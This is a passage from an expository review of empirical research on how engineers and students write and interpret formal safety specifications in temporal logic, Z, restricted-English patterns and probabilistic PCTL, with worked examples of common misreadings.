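The rise from 45% to 65% does not show that people had become better at the task. In 2023, participants who realised that a specification was invalid got no credit if they chose the wrong reason, whereas in 2024 there was only one way to call it invalid. The 2024 study also used a different game and longer formulas, with 43 to 97 symbols, and left out people who gave up. Adjusting for chance would put the 2023 group 18% of the way from guessing to a perfect score and the 2024 group 30% of the way, but this assumes that people who are unsure choose evenly among the answers, and the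 2023 participants did not.

### Better results with the Z notation

Older experiments had more favourable results. They used Z, a specification language that uses sets and logic to describe a system's state and the operations that change it. Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot's *Applying Software Metrics to Formal Specifications* reports four experiments with 120 people who knew Z and had training in logic, including 22 computing professionals. Participants chose which of four conclusions followed from a few lines of Z.

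One question concerned a nuclear reactor. The specification stated that if the cooler temperature exceeds its maximum, the reactor's status is not "OK". Participants had to decide what they could infer about the temperature from a status that is not "OK". They could infer nothing, because the specification allows other causes, but it is tempting to conclude that the cooler is too hot.

In the experiment on such if-then statements, people answered 90% of questions correctly when the material was realistic and 79% when it was about colours and shapes. They were correct 98% of the time when inferring q from "if p then q" and p, and between 73% and 85% of the time on the other three kinds of inference. People with more experience of Z did better.

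Vinter and colleagues warn against concluding that the advantage of realistic material favours domain experts, who read about systems they know. In their other experiments, the group with abstract material did better on many tasks. They also found signs that realistic material led people to accept conclusions because they were believable. The effect of formal notation varied as well. *A study of disjunctive and conjunctive reasoning in formal logic* (1997) found that it helped people reason about "and" and "or", whereas *Quantified reasoning in formal specification* (1997) found that many everyday errors with words like "all" and "some" carried over into Z.

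Some errors were also widely shared. In one task of a small pilot study, every participant made the same mistake when translating a simple piece of Z into English. A second reviewer is unlikely to catch such an error, because they would probably make it too.

Rewriting a formula may help more. For example, one missile specification in the paper states that if the missile is not at its target, the report is "Miss". A reader who knows that the report is "Hit" must reason backwards to conclude that the missile is at its target. Because "Hit" and "Miss" are the only possible reports, the specification can be rewritten equivalently as: if the report is "Hit", the missile is at its target. A statistical model that Vinter and colleagues fitted to their data predicts that this change would cut an expert's chance of missing the conclusion from 4.4% to 0.5%. They did not test this prediction on new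 readers.

Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer (2014), in *Formal Specification Comprehension*, tested 25 students in the last third of a course on Z. They answered 89% of questions about symbols correctly and 79% of those about if-then statements, but only 66% when one if-then statement was nested inside another. Their lowest score, 63%, was on questions about operations whose specification did not cover every situation. The researchers suspect that students read these specifications like programs, in which a variable keeps its value unless a line of code changes it. Some of the Brown students made the same assumption about the coloured lights.

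Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer present their results as a challenge to the earlier work, because most students understood if-then statements. Yet their 79% equals the score of Vinter's group with abstract material, which Vinter and colleagues took as evidence that even experienced engineers make many errors. The disagreement is mostly about whether one wrong answer in five is acceptable. A score of 79% seems respectable for students who have known the notation for about two months. It would be poor in a safety review, because someone who reads each formula correctly 79% of the time, with independent errors, gets ten in a row right only about one time in ten.

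The Z results are consistent with those from Lincoln Laboratory. The Z participants had training and no time pressure, and most of their questions were about what followed from a particular statement and fact. The capture-the-flag players, most of them new to logic, had to consider every plan that several conditions allowed on a given map. Approving a safety specification is closer to the capture-the-flag task, even for a reader who can answer the Z questions.

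### A game judged without tools

If engineers can write the winning condition as a formula, a model checker can determine whether a specification guarantees a win and, if not, produce a losing path. They would not normally check this by eye. In the 2024 game the condition is short: reach the goal within 30 steps and stay more than one square away from every opponent. Hurley and colleagues acknowledge that their task can be framed as verification, but they chose it because they needed an objectively correct answer to score people against. They treat "winning" as a substitute for intentions that are harder to write down, such as "watch out for nearby cyclists".

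This defence is only partly convincing. Low scores matter little for anything a team can formalize and check with a tool. But when a tool checks one formula against another, the second formula could also be wrong, so eventually a person has to judge whether a formula matches what people want. The experiments are relevant to that judgment, although an engineer could have more help with it than the participants had.

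Even the feedback group had limited help, because the software checked only the paths that people thought of. Hurley and colleagues propose generating paths that only just satisfy a specification, which is possible because STL can measure how close a path comes to violating a formula. Reviewers would then see borderline behaviour without having to imagine it. Siu and colleagues also suggest showing example behaviour, and asking people to choose between several specifications instead of approving or rejecting one. Neither study tested these ideas.

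Some evidence suggests that a good interface can let beginners use temporal logic. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), people with no training in logic used a tool called ASQ-IT to search for clips of a simulated driver behaving in particular ways. The tool's queries used LTLf, the version of LTL for finite traces. Participants could generally express what they were looking for and understand the results. One of the two main causes of error was that some people ignored the constraint on what happened between the start and end of a clip, which in a safety requirement could be the part that forbids the hazard.

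The incentives also differed from those in engineering. Participants earned money for correct answers but faced no extra penalty for approving an unsafe specification, whereas an engineer could face an accident or a legal claim. Half of the specifications in the 2023 experiment were faulty, and reviewers who expect nearly all specifications to be sound might search less carefully. For reasons like these, Siu and colleagues decline to estimate from their figures how people would perform in real robot validation.

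Neither experiment set out to recruit safety engineers, and no participant judged a formula for one of their own requirements. Knowledge of hazards might help with the step that participants found hardest, which was imagining how a system could obey its specification and still do harm. One participant in 2024 described pretending that the robot was "suicidal" and wanted to be caught, then checking whether the formula would prevent that. Engineers do something similar when they analyse hazards. Hurley and colleagues suggest testing people whose jobs involve finding such cases, including lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants, and safety engineers would be an obvious addition.

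## Restricted English and specification patterns tested on engineers

Researchers designed specification patterns so that engineers would not have to write or read temporal logic, the two tasks that went badly in the earlier experiments. The engineer picks a sentence template from a catalogue and fills in the blanks, and a tool supplies the corresponding formula. This helps only if the engineer picks the right template and interprets it to mean what the formula means.

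### How a pattern works

A pattern combines a behaviour (what must happen) with a scope (when the rule applies). For the robot cell, an engineer could choose the behaviour "it is always the case that P holds" and the scope "After Q until R", where P is the arm being stopped, Q is a person being in the cell and R is the reset. The tool then produces G((person ∧ ¬reset) → (stopped W reset)), which is equivalent to the earlier robot-cell formula. The engineer can't forget the G or write U instead of W, because both operators come from the catalogue.

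The usual scopes are "globally", "before R", "after Q", "between Q and R" and "after Q until R". The last two sound almost the same, but "between" applies only if R eventually happens. For the robot, "between" gives G((person ∧ ¬reset ∧ F reset) → (stopped U reset)), which allows the arm to move beside a person if nobody ever presses reset. Engineers using these patterns still have to choose between U and W, but they do so by choosing between two English phrases.

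Filipovikj and Seceleanu write in *Specifying Industrial System Requirements using Specification Patterns* that the first catalogue, from 1998, contained 13 patterns based on more than 500 requirements. Later catalogues added time limits, probabilities and standard English wording.

Salamah, Gates and colleagues found several errors both in the formulas from the original catalogue and in those from Prospec, a tool that guides users through it. They used a model checker to test each formula against short traces for which they already knew whether the formula should hold. An error in a formula affects every requirement that uses the pattern, but correcting the formula once repairs them all.

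### Patterns against raw logic

The largest comparison of patterns with LTL is a controlled experiment at the University of Vienna with 215 computer science students, 149 at bachelor's level and 66 at master's level. The researchers randomly assigned each student one of three languages: LTL, patterns, or an event-processing language. A rule in the event-processing language starts with a provisional verdict, which queries change when certain events occur.

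The students had a week to study a handout. They then had up to 90 minutes to translate rules from lending, hospital care and construction, working on paper with their notes. Three of the researchers independently graded every answer, once for grammar and once for meaning, and discussed any large disagreements. The researchers left out eight students whose data seemed unreliable. The table gives average marks for meaning.

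| Group | LTL | Event-processing language | Patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's students | 28% | 38% | 50% |
| Students from either course with at least a year of industry experience | 31% | 44% | 49% |

Both bachelor's and master's students did clearly better with patterns than with LTL. The master's students averaged 47% with patterns and 50% with the event-processing language, a difference that was not statistically significant. The advantage over LTL was smaller for grammar (69% against 57% for bachelor's students), so patterns mainly helped people express the right meaning. Patterns did not make the work measurably faster.

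Even with patterns, the average student earned about half the marks for meaning. The graders measured how correct each answer was, so this score is not comparable with the 47% error rate from Brown University. The score is still low for people who had a week to prepare, and the industry experience of some participants barely changed it. The rules resembled real regulations, but the students had not written them and had no tool to show them what their answers meant.

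### Reading the Hanfor patterns

In *An Empirical Study of the Intuitive Understanding of a Formal Pattern Language*, Henkel, Hauff and colleagues tested whether people interpret pattern sentences according to their formal meaning. They studied the language of Hanfor, a requirements tool with 27 patterns, more than half of which involve durations or deadlines. They recruited mostly computer scientists and requirements engineers, through contacts at a vehicle manufacturer and a university mailing list. After excluding one person who had misunderstood the task, they analysed 36 sets of answers.

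Each question showed a sentence with letters in place of real signals, such as "if R holds, then S holds as well". Below it, a diagram showed when each signal was on or off over about five seconds. Participants answered yes or no: did the diagram satisfy the sentence? Software determined the correct answer. The 68 questions covered 17 patterns, with four diagrams for each.

The 26 people with no training in the Hanfor language got 75% right, and the 10 with some training got 79%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Guessing would score about 50%, but the test was harder than everyday reading because the researchers deliberately included many borderline cases. On the simplest pattern, "it is always the case that R holds", people got 99% right.

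Henkel and colleagues conclude that the language is understandable without training, because industrial requirements mostly use the patterns that people read well. Their results only partly support this. One common pattern, "if R holds, then S holds after at most T time units", scored 86% with its hardest question excluded, but another they call common, "if R holds, then S holds for at least T time units", scored 69%.

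Experience in formal logic strongly predicted the score (a correlation of 0.647). Experience in requirements engineering did not predict it significantly (0.231), and both the best and the worst participants rated themselves highly in it. With only 36 people, the true correlation for requirements engineering could be anywhere from about zero to 0.5, so the study doesn't show that such experience is useless. The language is meant to hide logic, yet people who knew logic read it best. Thirty of the 36 rated their logic experience above 2 out of 5, so a typical engineering team might score lower.

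Henkel and colleagues suggest that people trained in temporal logic have this advantage because they already use words like "afterwards" in their technical senses, and because they may find it easier to ignore what a physical system would do before or after the diagram. Domain experts are valuable because they think about the physical system, so if the second reason is right, their expertise could sometimes mislead them here.

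### A sentence that nearly everyone misread

On four questions, only 11% to 17% of participants gave the correct answer. All four used the phrase "once R becomes satisfied", as in the pattern "once R becomes satisfied, it holds for at least S time units". Suppose the required time is two seconds, and R is already on when the diagram begins and goes off after one second. A natural answer is that this violates the requirement, because R was on for one second instead of two.

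In the Hanfor language, the diagram satisfies the requirement because "becomes satisfied" refers to a change from off to on. R is on from the start and never changes from off to on during the diagram, so the two-second rule never applies.

More than 80% of the participants chose the same wrong reading of the formula, whereas guessing would have produced about half correct answers. They seem to have assumed that R was still off just before the diagram began, which is sensible for a real machine because it would have had an earlier state. Training in logic hardly helped, since the participants who had it scored only 13% to 20% on these questions. The four questions made up 6% of the test but produced about a fifth of all the errors.

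The same misreading could matter in a safety requirement. An engineer might write "once the gas alarm becomes active, the valve is shut for at least 600 seconds". If a power cut restarts the controller while the alarm is already sounding, the controller detects no change from off to on, so the formula doesn't require the valve to shut. Rereading the English is unlikely to reveal that the specification is too weak.

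Some phrases change meaning within the language. "R holds after at most 2 seconds" requires R to hold permanently from then on, but in "if R holds, then S holds after at most 2 seconds", S only has to hold briefly. The designers had introduced this inconsistency by accident, and the researchers left it in to see which meaning people expected. On the permanent version, 53% gave the correct answers, compared with about 90% on the brief one.

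The brief version is a dangerous way to write "if the guard opens, then the blade is stopped after at most 2 seconds", because it lets the blade start again a moment later. Most participants understood this when the sentence used R and S instead of a guard and a blade. The study can't show whether they would read a sentence about a blade the same way, since a sensible reader would expect the blade to stay stopped.

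### What engineers mean by "if"

A more basic disagreement concerns the word "if". The sentence "if R holds, then S holds as well" allows S to hold when R does not, but 36% of Henkel's participants judged a diagram showing this to be a violation, including five of the six people with little or no training in logic. An engineer who reads the sentence this way would think that "if the gate is open, the warning lamp is on" also forbids a lamp that stays on all the time, although the formula allows it.

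People who work with requirements often read "if" as "if and only if." In *How Do Practitioners Interpret Conditionals in Requirements?* (2021), Fischbach, Frattini and colleagues surveyed 104 practitioners, nearly all working in Germany, about 12 conditional sentences. For each sentence, they asked what happens if the condition is not met. In 47% of answers, the practitioners said the consequence must not happen, which is the "if and only if" reading. In 51%, they said the sentence doesn't specify what happens, which is the logical reading.

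They also disagreed about timing. "While" was fairly clear, but they were split over whether "if" and "when" mean that the consequence comes at the same moment, immediately afterwards or at some later time. Software that drafts pattern sentences can also confuse these timings. In *Developing controlled natural language for formal specification patterns using AI assistants* (Garanina, Zyubin and Anureev, 2025), an AI assistant worded G(trigger → reaction) as "After 'trigger', 'reaction' must occur", although the formula requires the reaction at the same moment as the trigger.

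Practitioners disagreed about what "if" implies even when the system was familiar. Fischbach and colleagues took some sentences from a Mercedes-Benz document about an automatic car door, which they expected everyone to understand, and others from aerospace documents, which they expected few to know well. Practitioners were split almost evenly on both, leaning slightly towards "if and only if" for the car door (54%) and slightly the other way for the aerospace systems.

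Defining conditionals in advance should end such disputes, but designers of restricted languages have chosen different definitions. Fischbach and colleagues note that the creators of EARS, a widely used set of requirement templates, propose reading conditionals as "if and only if", whereas Hanfor uses the plain logical "if". An engineer who switches from one to the other could keep writing the same sentences without noticing that their meaning has changed.

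### Choosing the right pattern

The Hanfor study gave people a finished sentence, but engineers formalizing their own requirements also have to choose the sentence. Two studies tested that step, with very different results.

Mondragon and Salamah's *Supporting Documentation for the 2003 SPS-Prospec Experiment* describes a test with students, researchers and instructors from computer science departments at three American universities. After a 30-minute tutorial, participants chose a behaviour and a scope for ten requirements written in English. They used Prospec for five and the original catalogue's website for the other five. Prospec guides users with questions and diagrams, while the website only describes the patterns.

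Between 26 and 33 people answered each item. Based on totals from the published tables, about one in five answers matched the researchers' choice, and none matched for three of the ten requirements. The tables combine the answers from both tools, so they don't show whether Prospec helped.

One of those three requirements was "A list shall remove all its elements before it can be deleted." Of the 33 people who answered, 15 chose the pattern in which one event must precede another, with the scope "globally". This pattern only requires the list to have been empty at some earlier time, although it seems to match the English word "before". A program could therefore empty the list, refill it and delete it while it still has elements in it. The researchers' answer forbids deletion from any moment when the list contains something until it is empty. An engineer who wants a pressure chamber vented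 before its door opens could make the same mistake, and the formula would then allow the door to open even if the chamber had been pressurised again since it was vented.

A reading test would not reveal this mistake, because people can understand a sentence and still choose it for a requirement that needs a stronger one. In the Hanfor study, 78% and 89% of participants correctly answered the two questions that tested the phrase "S previously held".

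Another item required a train to stay out of closed gates and keep its distance from the train in front, from the moment of maximum braking until it stops. Nineteen of 33 people chose the scope "between", and only ten chose the correct one, "after … until". The "between" version places no restriction on the train if the brakes fail and it never stops, which is the case a railway safety engineer would worry about most.

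The low overall score is partly due to strict marking. For a requirement to reduce the braking force when the wheels slip, 22 of 30 people chose some form of "response", meaning that the reduction must follow the slip. The researchers wanted the force to stay reduced until the slipping ends, but the English supports either reading. For one other requirement, the documentation gives two different correct answers in separate places. The choices for the list and the train are still wrong, because in each case a short trace can satisfy the chosen formula while doing something that the English forbids.

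### Five practitioners at Scania

Filipovikj and Seceleanu had much better results at Scania, the Swedish truck manufacturer. Five employees, including a requirements coach and an information and safety architect, each formalized six requirements for the fuel-level display. They used ProPaS, a tool that shows the finished English sentence, the formula and a diagram of the pattern. In 27 of 30 cases, the employee's specification was equivalent to one prepared by a formal-methods expert.

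This study is closer to a safety engineer's work than anything else in this section, because practitioners wrote specifications for a real product made by their own company. The task was also much easier than the Prospec experiment. Participants chose from five ready-made combinations of behaviour and scope, instead of 25, and could ask a researcher in the room for help. One participant noticed that requirements without a time limit nearly always took the same pattern and chose it for those without much hesitation. With so few participants and requirements, the 90% result indicates what is possible but is not an estimate of how engineers perform.

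One development engineer wrongly used a "within T seconds" pattern for two requirements that had no time limit, and had to invent a time to fill the blank. One of these requirements was that when the parking brake is off, the gauge must never show more fuel than the tank contains. The engineer's version allows the gauge to show too much fuel as long as it corrects itself within the invented time.

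The safety architect made the other mistake, on the longest requirement, which combined several conditions with a time limit. That requirement took participants about 15 minutes on average, compared with two or three for each of the others. (The paper gives 12 minutes, apparently because it divides the total for five people by six.)

The participants liked the method but were less sure of their results. Only two of the five agreed that they could easily select the right pattern, and one did not feel confident using the tool. Two wanted the diagram to show their own requirement instead of the general pattern. Filipovikj and Seceleanu consider the main remaining difficulty to be giving engineers without formal training a way to check that they have specified the behaviour they meant.

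### When patterns are good enough

Engineers who would otherwise write LTL by hand have strong reason to use patterns. Patterns prevent missing G operators and misplaced brackets, and students translated rules more accurately with them. Filipovikj and Seceleanu describe earlier studies at Bosch and Scania in which formal-methods experts could express most automotive requirements with patterns, and at Bosch a small subset of the patterns was enough for most requirements. A company could therefore choose a short list of patterns and train its staff on the borderline cases of each, which is a much smaller task than teaching them temporal logic.

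The drawback of familiar words is that an engineer who reads "once", "between" or "if" has no reason to suspect a special meaning, whereas one who has forgotten the difference between U and W can see an unfamiliar symbol and look it up. A pattern therefore seems safe for a simple rule such as "the pressure is always below the limit", but an engineer using one with a deadline, a starting event or a scope should also check it against a few traces. These should include one that starts with the triggering condition already true and one in which the expected ending never comes.

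Better wording could prevent some misreadings. Henkel and colleagues propose adding "persistently" where a signal must stay on and "immediately" where it must come on without delay. They warn that too many such words would make the sentences hard to read, and they had not yet tested the new versions. Their study used only the scope "globally", so it did not test how well engineers distinguish "between" from "after … until".

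There is even less evidence about most other restricted languages. Darif, El Boussaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Natural Language for Requirements Specification*, reviewed 133 studies of such languages, including the language used by NASA's FRET tool, which translates restricted English into temporal logic. A quarter of the studies reported no validation, and another 35% offered only worked examples. Industrial case studies made up 24%, and 21 of the 133 studies reported that a company had adopted the method. Under the review's definition, an industrial case study may involve only researchers applying the language to a company's requirements, without any engineer at the company writing or reading a sentence in it.

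## Probabilistic requirements written in PCTL

Sensors can miss people and brakes sometimes fail, so an engineer may require only that the robot arm stops in time with high probability. LTL can't express this, because an LTL formula is either true or false of each trace. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) adds an operator, P, that bounds the probability of a behaviour. Where the writer puts P in the formula can change the requirement completely.

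### The P operator

PCTL formulas describe models in which each state has fixed probabilities of leading to other states. *The P operator*, a manual page for the widely used probabilistic model checker PRISM, defines P>0.98[φ] as true in a state if the paths from that state that satisfy φ have a total probability above 0.98. The brackets contain the familiar operators, often with a time limit. In this kind of model the limit counts steps, so F≤7 means "within seven steps", and F≤1 means "within one second" only if each step lasts a second. If a step lasts a tenth of a second, F≤1 requires the arm to stop within that time.

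*Probabilistic Formal Modelling to Uncover and Interpret Interaction Styles* gives the grammars of PCTL and a larger logic, PCTL\*, both of which PRISM can check. In PCTL, each P contains a single temporal operator, so an F nested inside a G needs its own P. PCTL\* allows any LTL formula inside a P.

### One requirement, two formulas

Suppose an engineer writes: "The arm stops within one second of a person entering, with probability at least 0.99." Let *person* be true only at the moment somebody enters, and let each step last one second. The sentence has at least two reasonable translations:

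- **Per entry:** P≥1[G(person → P≥0.99[F≤1 stopped])]. Whenever somebody enters, the chance that the arm stops in time must be at least 0.99.
- **Whole run:** P≥0.99[G(person → F≤1 stopped)]. The chance that the arm never stops late, however many people enter, must be at least 0.99. This formula needs PCTL\*, because F stands inside G without its own P.

If each entry independently fails with probability 0.005, the arm stops in time with probability 0.995, and the per-entry formula holds. The chance of no failures drops below 0.99 after three entries and is about 0.61 (0.995¹⁰⁰) after 100. To reach 0.99 over 100 entries, the failure probability per entry would have to be about 0.0001, fifty times lower. An engineer who wants 0.99 for the whole run but writes the per-entry formula could therefore approve a far less reliable brake than intended.

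The per-entry formula is not always the weaker one, though:

| Robot | Per entry | Whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Each entry independently fails with probability 0.005, and people keep entering | satisfied | violated |
| The sensor is dead from the start with probability 0.005, and otherwise the arm always stops in time | violated | satisfied |
| The arm never stops, but anyone enters in only 0.5% of runs | violated | satisfied |

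The last robot is unsafe, but it satisfies the whole-run formula because nearly all of its runs contain no entry. An engineer could avoid the problem in the first row by limiting that formula to a fixed period. For an eight-hour shift, G would become G≤28800.

As in LTL, F does not require the arm to stay stopped. Omitting G also limits the check to the start, as in LTL, because PRISM by default reports only whether a property holds in the model's initial state, according to its *Syntax And Semantics*. Lecture slides on PRISM's website introduce PCTL with an example without G, which says that if a message is sent, it arrives within 10 steps with probability at least 0.95. The formula is correct for a single state, but a student who pasted it into PRISM would test only messages sent at the start.

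### Best-case and worst-case decisions

Some models include choices with no assigned probability, such as whether the controller brakes at once or finishes its weld first. In PRISM, a rule for making all such choices is called a strategy, and P≥0.99[φ] holds only if every strategy gives φ a probability of at least 0.99. If the arm stops in time with probability 0.999 when it brakes at once but 0.90 when it finishes the weld, the requirement fails. PRISM would return 0.90 for the query Pmin=? and 0.999 for Pmax=?.

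If the team is still designing the controller, 0.999 means that a good enough one exists, and PRISM can generate the strategy that achieves it. If a human operator will make the choice instead, only 0.90 is guaranteed, and an engineer who reports Pmax as the robot's reliability is assuming that the operator will always choose well.

*Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (Ohlmann, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2025) explains that when a requirement has several P operators, model checking often allows a different strategy for each, whereas generating a controller requires one strategy for the whole formula. A robot might have one strategy that stops it in time with probability 0.99 and another that finishes its work on schedule with probability 0.9, but no strategy that does both. Two separate Pmax queries would make both requirements look achievable together.

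### How FRET turns a sentence into a formula

NASA's restricted-English tool, FRET, originally had no way to express probabilities. Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language*, added a field for them. An engineer could now write the robot requirement as "whenever person the arm shall with probability >= 0.99 within 1 tick satisfy stopped", where a tick is one step. FRET builds the formula from the inside out:

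1. The timing and the response give F≤1 stopped.
2. The probability gives P≥0.99[F≤1 stopped].
3. The condition, "whenever person", gives G(person → P≥0.99[F≤1 stopped]).
4. A scope, such as "in automatic mode", would restrict the formula to part of the run. There is none here, so FRET only adds the outer P≥1.

The result is the per-entry formula. The designers considered putting the probability at the start of the sentence, where it would also have covered the condition. They rejected this partly because a requirement whose condition rarely occurs could then be satisfied even if the response always failed, as with the last robot in the table.

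That was a sensible decision, but an engineer who wants the probability to apply to the whole run can't write that directly, because FRET's response field accepts only a plain condition without temporal operators. The engineer would have to add a signal to the model, perhaps called *late*, that turns on after any missed stop, and then require that, with probability at least 0.99, it never turns on.

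In FRET, "whenever" applies at every step at which the condition is true, while "upon" applies when the condition changes from false to true. If the *person* signal stays on while somebody is inside, "upon" checks the arm once per entry and "whenever" checks it at every step. "Upon" also covers a condition that is already true at the start, so it avoids the problem with Hanfor's "once R becomes satisfied". If the writer leaves out the timing, even by mistake, FRET assumes "eventually", which sets no deadline.

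One of the published aviation requirements shows how such a definition can matter. It asks that, upon a runway incursion, a detector "detects the incursion before an unsafe separation distance is reached", with high probability. FRET translates "before" with an operator called release, which is satisfied here if detection comes first or if the unsafe distance is never reached. A detector that never works therefore passes whenever the aircraft stay far enough apart. The company may have wanted this, but the formula is too weak for someone who wanted every incursion detected.

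### How the designers checked the translation

FRET now has 560 combinations of scope, condition, probability and timing, up from 160. To look for errors in the formulas it generates for them, Mavridou and colleagues created more than 7,000 small random models covering all the combinations. A separate program, the oracle, used the fields of each requirement sentence to determine whether a model should satisfy the requirement. PRISM then checked the generated formula on the same model, and the researchers investigated any disagreement.

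This process caught a mistake in the formulas for requirements that apply during a mode. The researchers had used a setting called "optional" where they needed "weak", so the formula imposed no constraint if the mode never ended. This is the same error as choosing "between" instead of "after … until". The researchers, who were experienced in formal logic and were building a tool to help others avoid such errors, write that manual inspection could easily have missed the mistake.

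The oracle is described as comparing the required probability with that of each successful path separately, whereas P adds up the probabilities of all the successful paths. Suppose the arm stops after one step with probability 0.6 and otherwise after two. It is certain to stop, but neither path reaches 0.99 alone, so an oracle that worked exactly as described would wrongly mark the requirement as violated. PRISM would have given the opposite result and exposed the problem, so the actual program probably differs from its description.

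The paper also proves that the translation always finishes and produces a grammatical formula, but the proof doesn't cover whether the formula has the right meaning. The evidence for that comes from tests on random models, which compare each formula with the designers' own understanding of the sentence. These tests can't show whether an engineer would understand the sentence the same way.

### Coverage and accuracy

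To evaluate the new version, Mavridou and colleagues collected 391 requirements from research papers, a public benchmark and an aviation project at the aerospace company RTX. They could express 334 of them, or 85%. Most of the other 57 needed features that FRET also lacked for non-probabilistic requirements, such as a time window that doesn't start at zero. In one example, the probability of a network becoming full between 0.5 and 2 time units had to be below 0.1.

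This figure measures whether a requirement can be written in FRET, not whether an engineer would translate it accurately. The tool's designers did the translating, often from an existing formula. They also left out requirements that PCTL\* can't express, such as limits on long-run averages, so the 85% applies only to the requirements that remained.

The requirements in the sample were also simpler than many safety requirements. At least 179 of the 334 had neither a scope nor a condition, so they did not require a choice between a per-entry and a whole-run interpretation. Only 14 requirements had scopes, and seven of those were among the 21 from the RTX project. RTX's engineers were surprised that scopes were rare in the literature, because modes are common in control software.

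The RTX project provides the only evidence on accuracy. The researchers expressed all 21 requirements and confirmed their meaning with the company in about 30 hours of discussion, or nearly an hour and a half per requirement. The company's representatives, who already knew formal logic, said the tool would make PCTL\* accessible to typical engineers, but no typical engineer tried it in the evaluation. The representatives also said that users need a short learning period before their formulas always match their intentions, and that conditions and modes in particular are harder than a novice would expect.

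### Catalogues of probabilistic patterns

Grunske published the first well-known catalogue of probabilistic patterns in 2008, with eight patterns and a restricted English grammar. It drew on requirements from transport and defence, and FRET's evaluation later included 133 of them. But a year later, Zhang, Grunske and colleagues wrote in *A Formal Syntax for Probabilistic Timed Property Sequence Charts* that the textual notations were still rather complex and that developers had trouble specifying what they intended. They proposed diagrams instead, but gave no measurements of how much trouble developers had or how much the diagrams helped.

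Their example also shows that a correctly written formula can contain the wrong number. A car warns the one behind it. The warning arrives with probability 0.9, and the driver reacts in time with probability 0.99. The researchers multiply the two and require a probability of at least 0.89. That bound describes how well they expect the system to work, but a safety requirement should come from how many collisions people are willing to accept. A bound of 0.89 would allow the warning to fail in about one in nine dangerous encounters.

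*Aligning Qualitative, Real-Time, and Probabilistic Property Specification Patterns* (Autili, Grunske and colleagues, 2015) merged the existing catalogues and added 40 new or extended patterns. *A Property Specification Pattern Catalog for Real-Time* (2022) puts the total at 58. An accompanying tool, PSPWizard, produces the formulas, and the researchers applied it to industrial requirements. As with FRET, this shows that the patterns can express such requirements, but not that engineers choose the right ones.

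### What is known about the people who use PCTL

Several differently worded searches found no controlled study of people writing or reading PCTL, though one may exist. Researchers regularly assert that the task is hard. In *Towards Light-Weight Probabilistic Model Checking*, Konur (2014) calls writing properties "very daunting and error-prone for nonexperts" and proposes generating them from ordinary language. In *RoboCertProb*, Ye and Woodcock (2024) considered PCTL\* unsuitable for roboticists, so they designed a restricted English for them. In *Mission Specification Patterns for Mobile Robots*, Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues (2022) evaluated their patterns without robotics engineers and called for a study that includes them.

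The closest experiment tested how people make decisions from the results of probabilistic verification. In *An Analysis of Displays for Probabilistic Robotic Mission Verification Results*, O'Brien and Arkin asked 41 people, with an average age of 24, to choose between a robot and a human team for each of five dangerous missions. Everyone could see graphs of how the chance of success changed with the time allowed or the distance permitted from the goal. Three of the four groups also saw a summary that combined these into one result, shown as a number, a bar or a symbol.

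In three missions the robot was certain either to succeed or to fail, so the correct decision was clear. People who saw a summary chose wrongly in 3 of 96 decisions, compared with 5 of 27 for people who had only the graphs. The kind of summary made little difference. O'Brien and Arkin suggest that the graphs-only group misread the graphs or combined the time and distance results incorrectly. An engineer also has to combine probabilities to see that a probability of 0.995 per entry becomes 0.61 over 100 entries.

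Of the 41 people, 29 sent the robot on the mission with a 70% probability of success, and 23 sent it on the other remaining mission, which had a 30% probability. Neither sending the robot nor keeping it back was wrong, since the human team faced risks too, but the answers show that people can disagree widely about whether a given probability is safe enough. The experiment gives no error rate for PCTL because nobody saw a formula and the missions were imaginary.

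Some findings about LTL should also apply to PCTL, which uses the same temporal operators G, F, X and U. Someone who forgets a G or thinks that U means W in LTL would probably make the same mistake inside PCTL's P operator. *Little Tricky Logic* therefore provides a reasonable list of errors to look for. Czepa, Amiri and colleagues found an advantage for patterns over LTL in the University of Vienna experiment, but this is weaker evidence for PCTL because none of their patterns involved probabilities.

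The error rates themselves don't carry over to PCTL. Choosing a bound, placing the P operator and deciding between best and worst case all create new chances for error, but probabilistic tools also offer some protection. A strict PCTL parser would reject the whole-run formula, so its writer would have to decide what probability to attach to the inner F. An engineer can also use P=? in PRISM to compute the probability instead of getting a yes or no. For a robot that fails independently at each entry while people keep entering, the whole-run query returns 0, which should prompt a safety engineer to recheck the formula.

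## Specification errors found in industrial and research verification projects

In verification projects, people specify a whole system, check it with tools and sometimes report what went wrong. This provides different evidence from experiments, in which people perform tasks that researchers set. Three well-known cases are flight guidance work at Rockwell Collins, hardware verification at IBM and an audit of three distributed systems that already had complete proofs.

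### Flight guidance at Rockwell Collins

A flight guidance system compares an aircraft's position, speed and attitude with the desired values and computes pitch and roll commands to reduce the difference. Its mode logic decides which functions, such as holding a selected heading, are guiding the aircraft. *Proving the Shalls*, by Miller, Tribble and colleagues, describes how the avionics company Rockwell Collins worked with the University of Minnesota and NASA in the early 2000s to check every requirement for an example of this mode logic. They designed the example to be as large and complex as a typical product, but it was not in service.

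The team first wrote the requirements as ordinary English sentences containing the word "shall". They then built a model of the mode logic by hand and simulated it with mock cockpit displays. The model had 41 inputs and 29 outputs. They translated each sentence into a formula by hand, and a model checker checked the formula against the model. Most translations took a few minutes, and the model checker could verify all 281 formulas in less than an hour.

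The formulas used computation tree logic (CTL), the non-probabilistic relative of PCTL. In CTL, AG p means that p holds in every state the system can reach, and AX p means that p holds in every possible next state. One requirement was that if the pilot's guidance cues are off, they shall be displayed when the autopilot is engaged. With shorter names, the team's formula was:

AG((¬cues ∧ ¬autopilot) → AX(autopilot → cues))

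The formula requires that if the cues and the autopilot are both off now and the autopilot is on in the next state, the cues must also be on in that state. This takes "when the autopilot is engaged" to mean the moment of engagement. If the cues went off while the autopilot was already on, the formula would not require them to come back on, so it would be too weak for someone who read "when" as "as long as". The engineers probably did mean the moment of engagement, because they listed the events that turn a function on separately from the conditions that must hold while it runs. The translation took only a few minutes, but it still involved choosing between these two readings.

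The team's model computed each response in a single step, so they needed only two kinds of formula, one about single states and one about a state and its possible successors. They never had to write "until" or "eventually", the operators that caused the most trouble at Brown University. Engineers whose systems respond after a delay would have a harder task.

### English, formula or model

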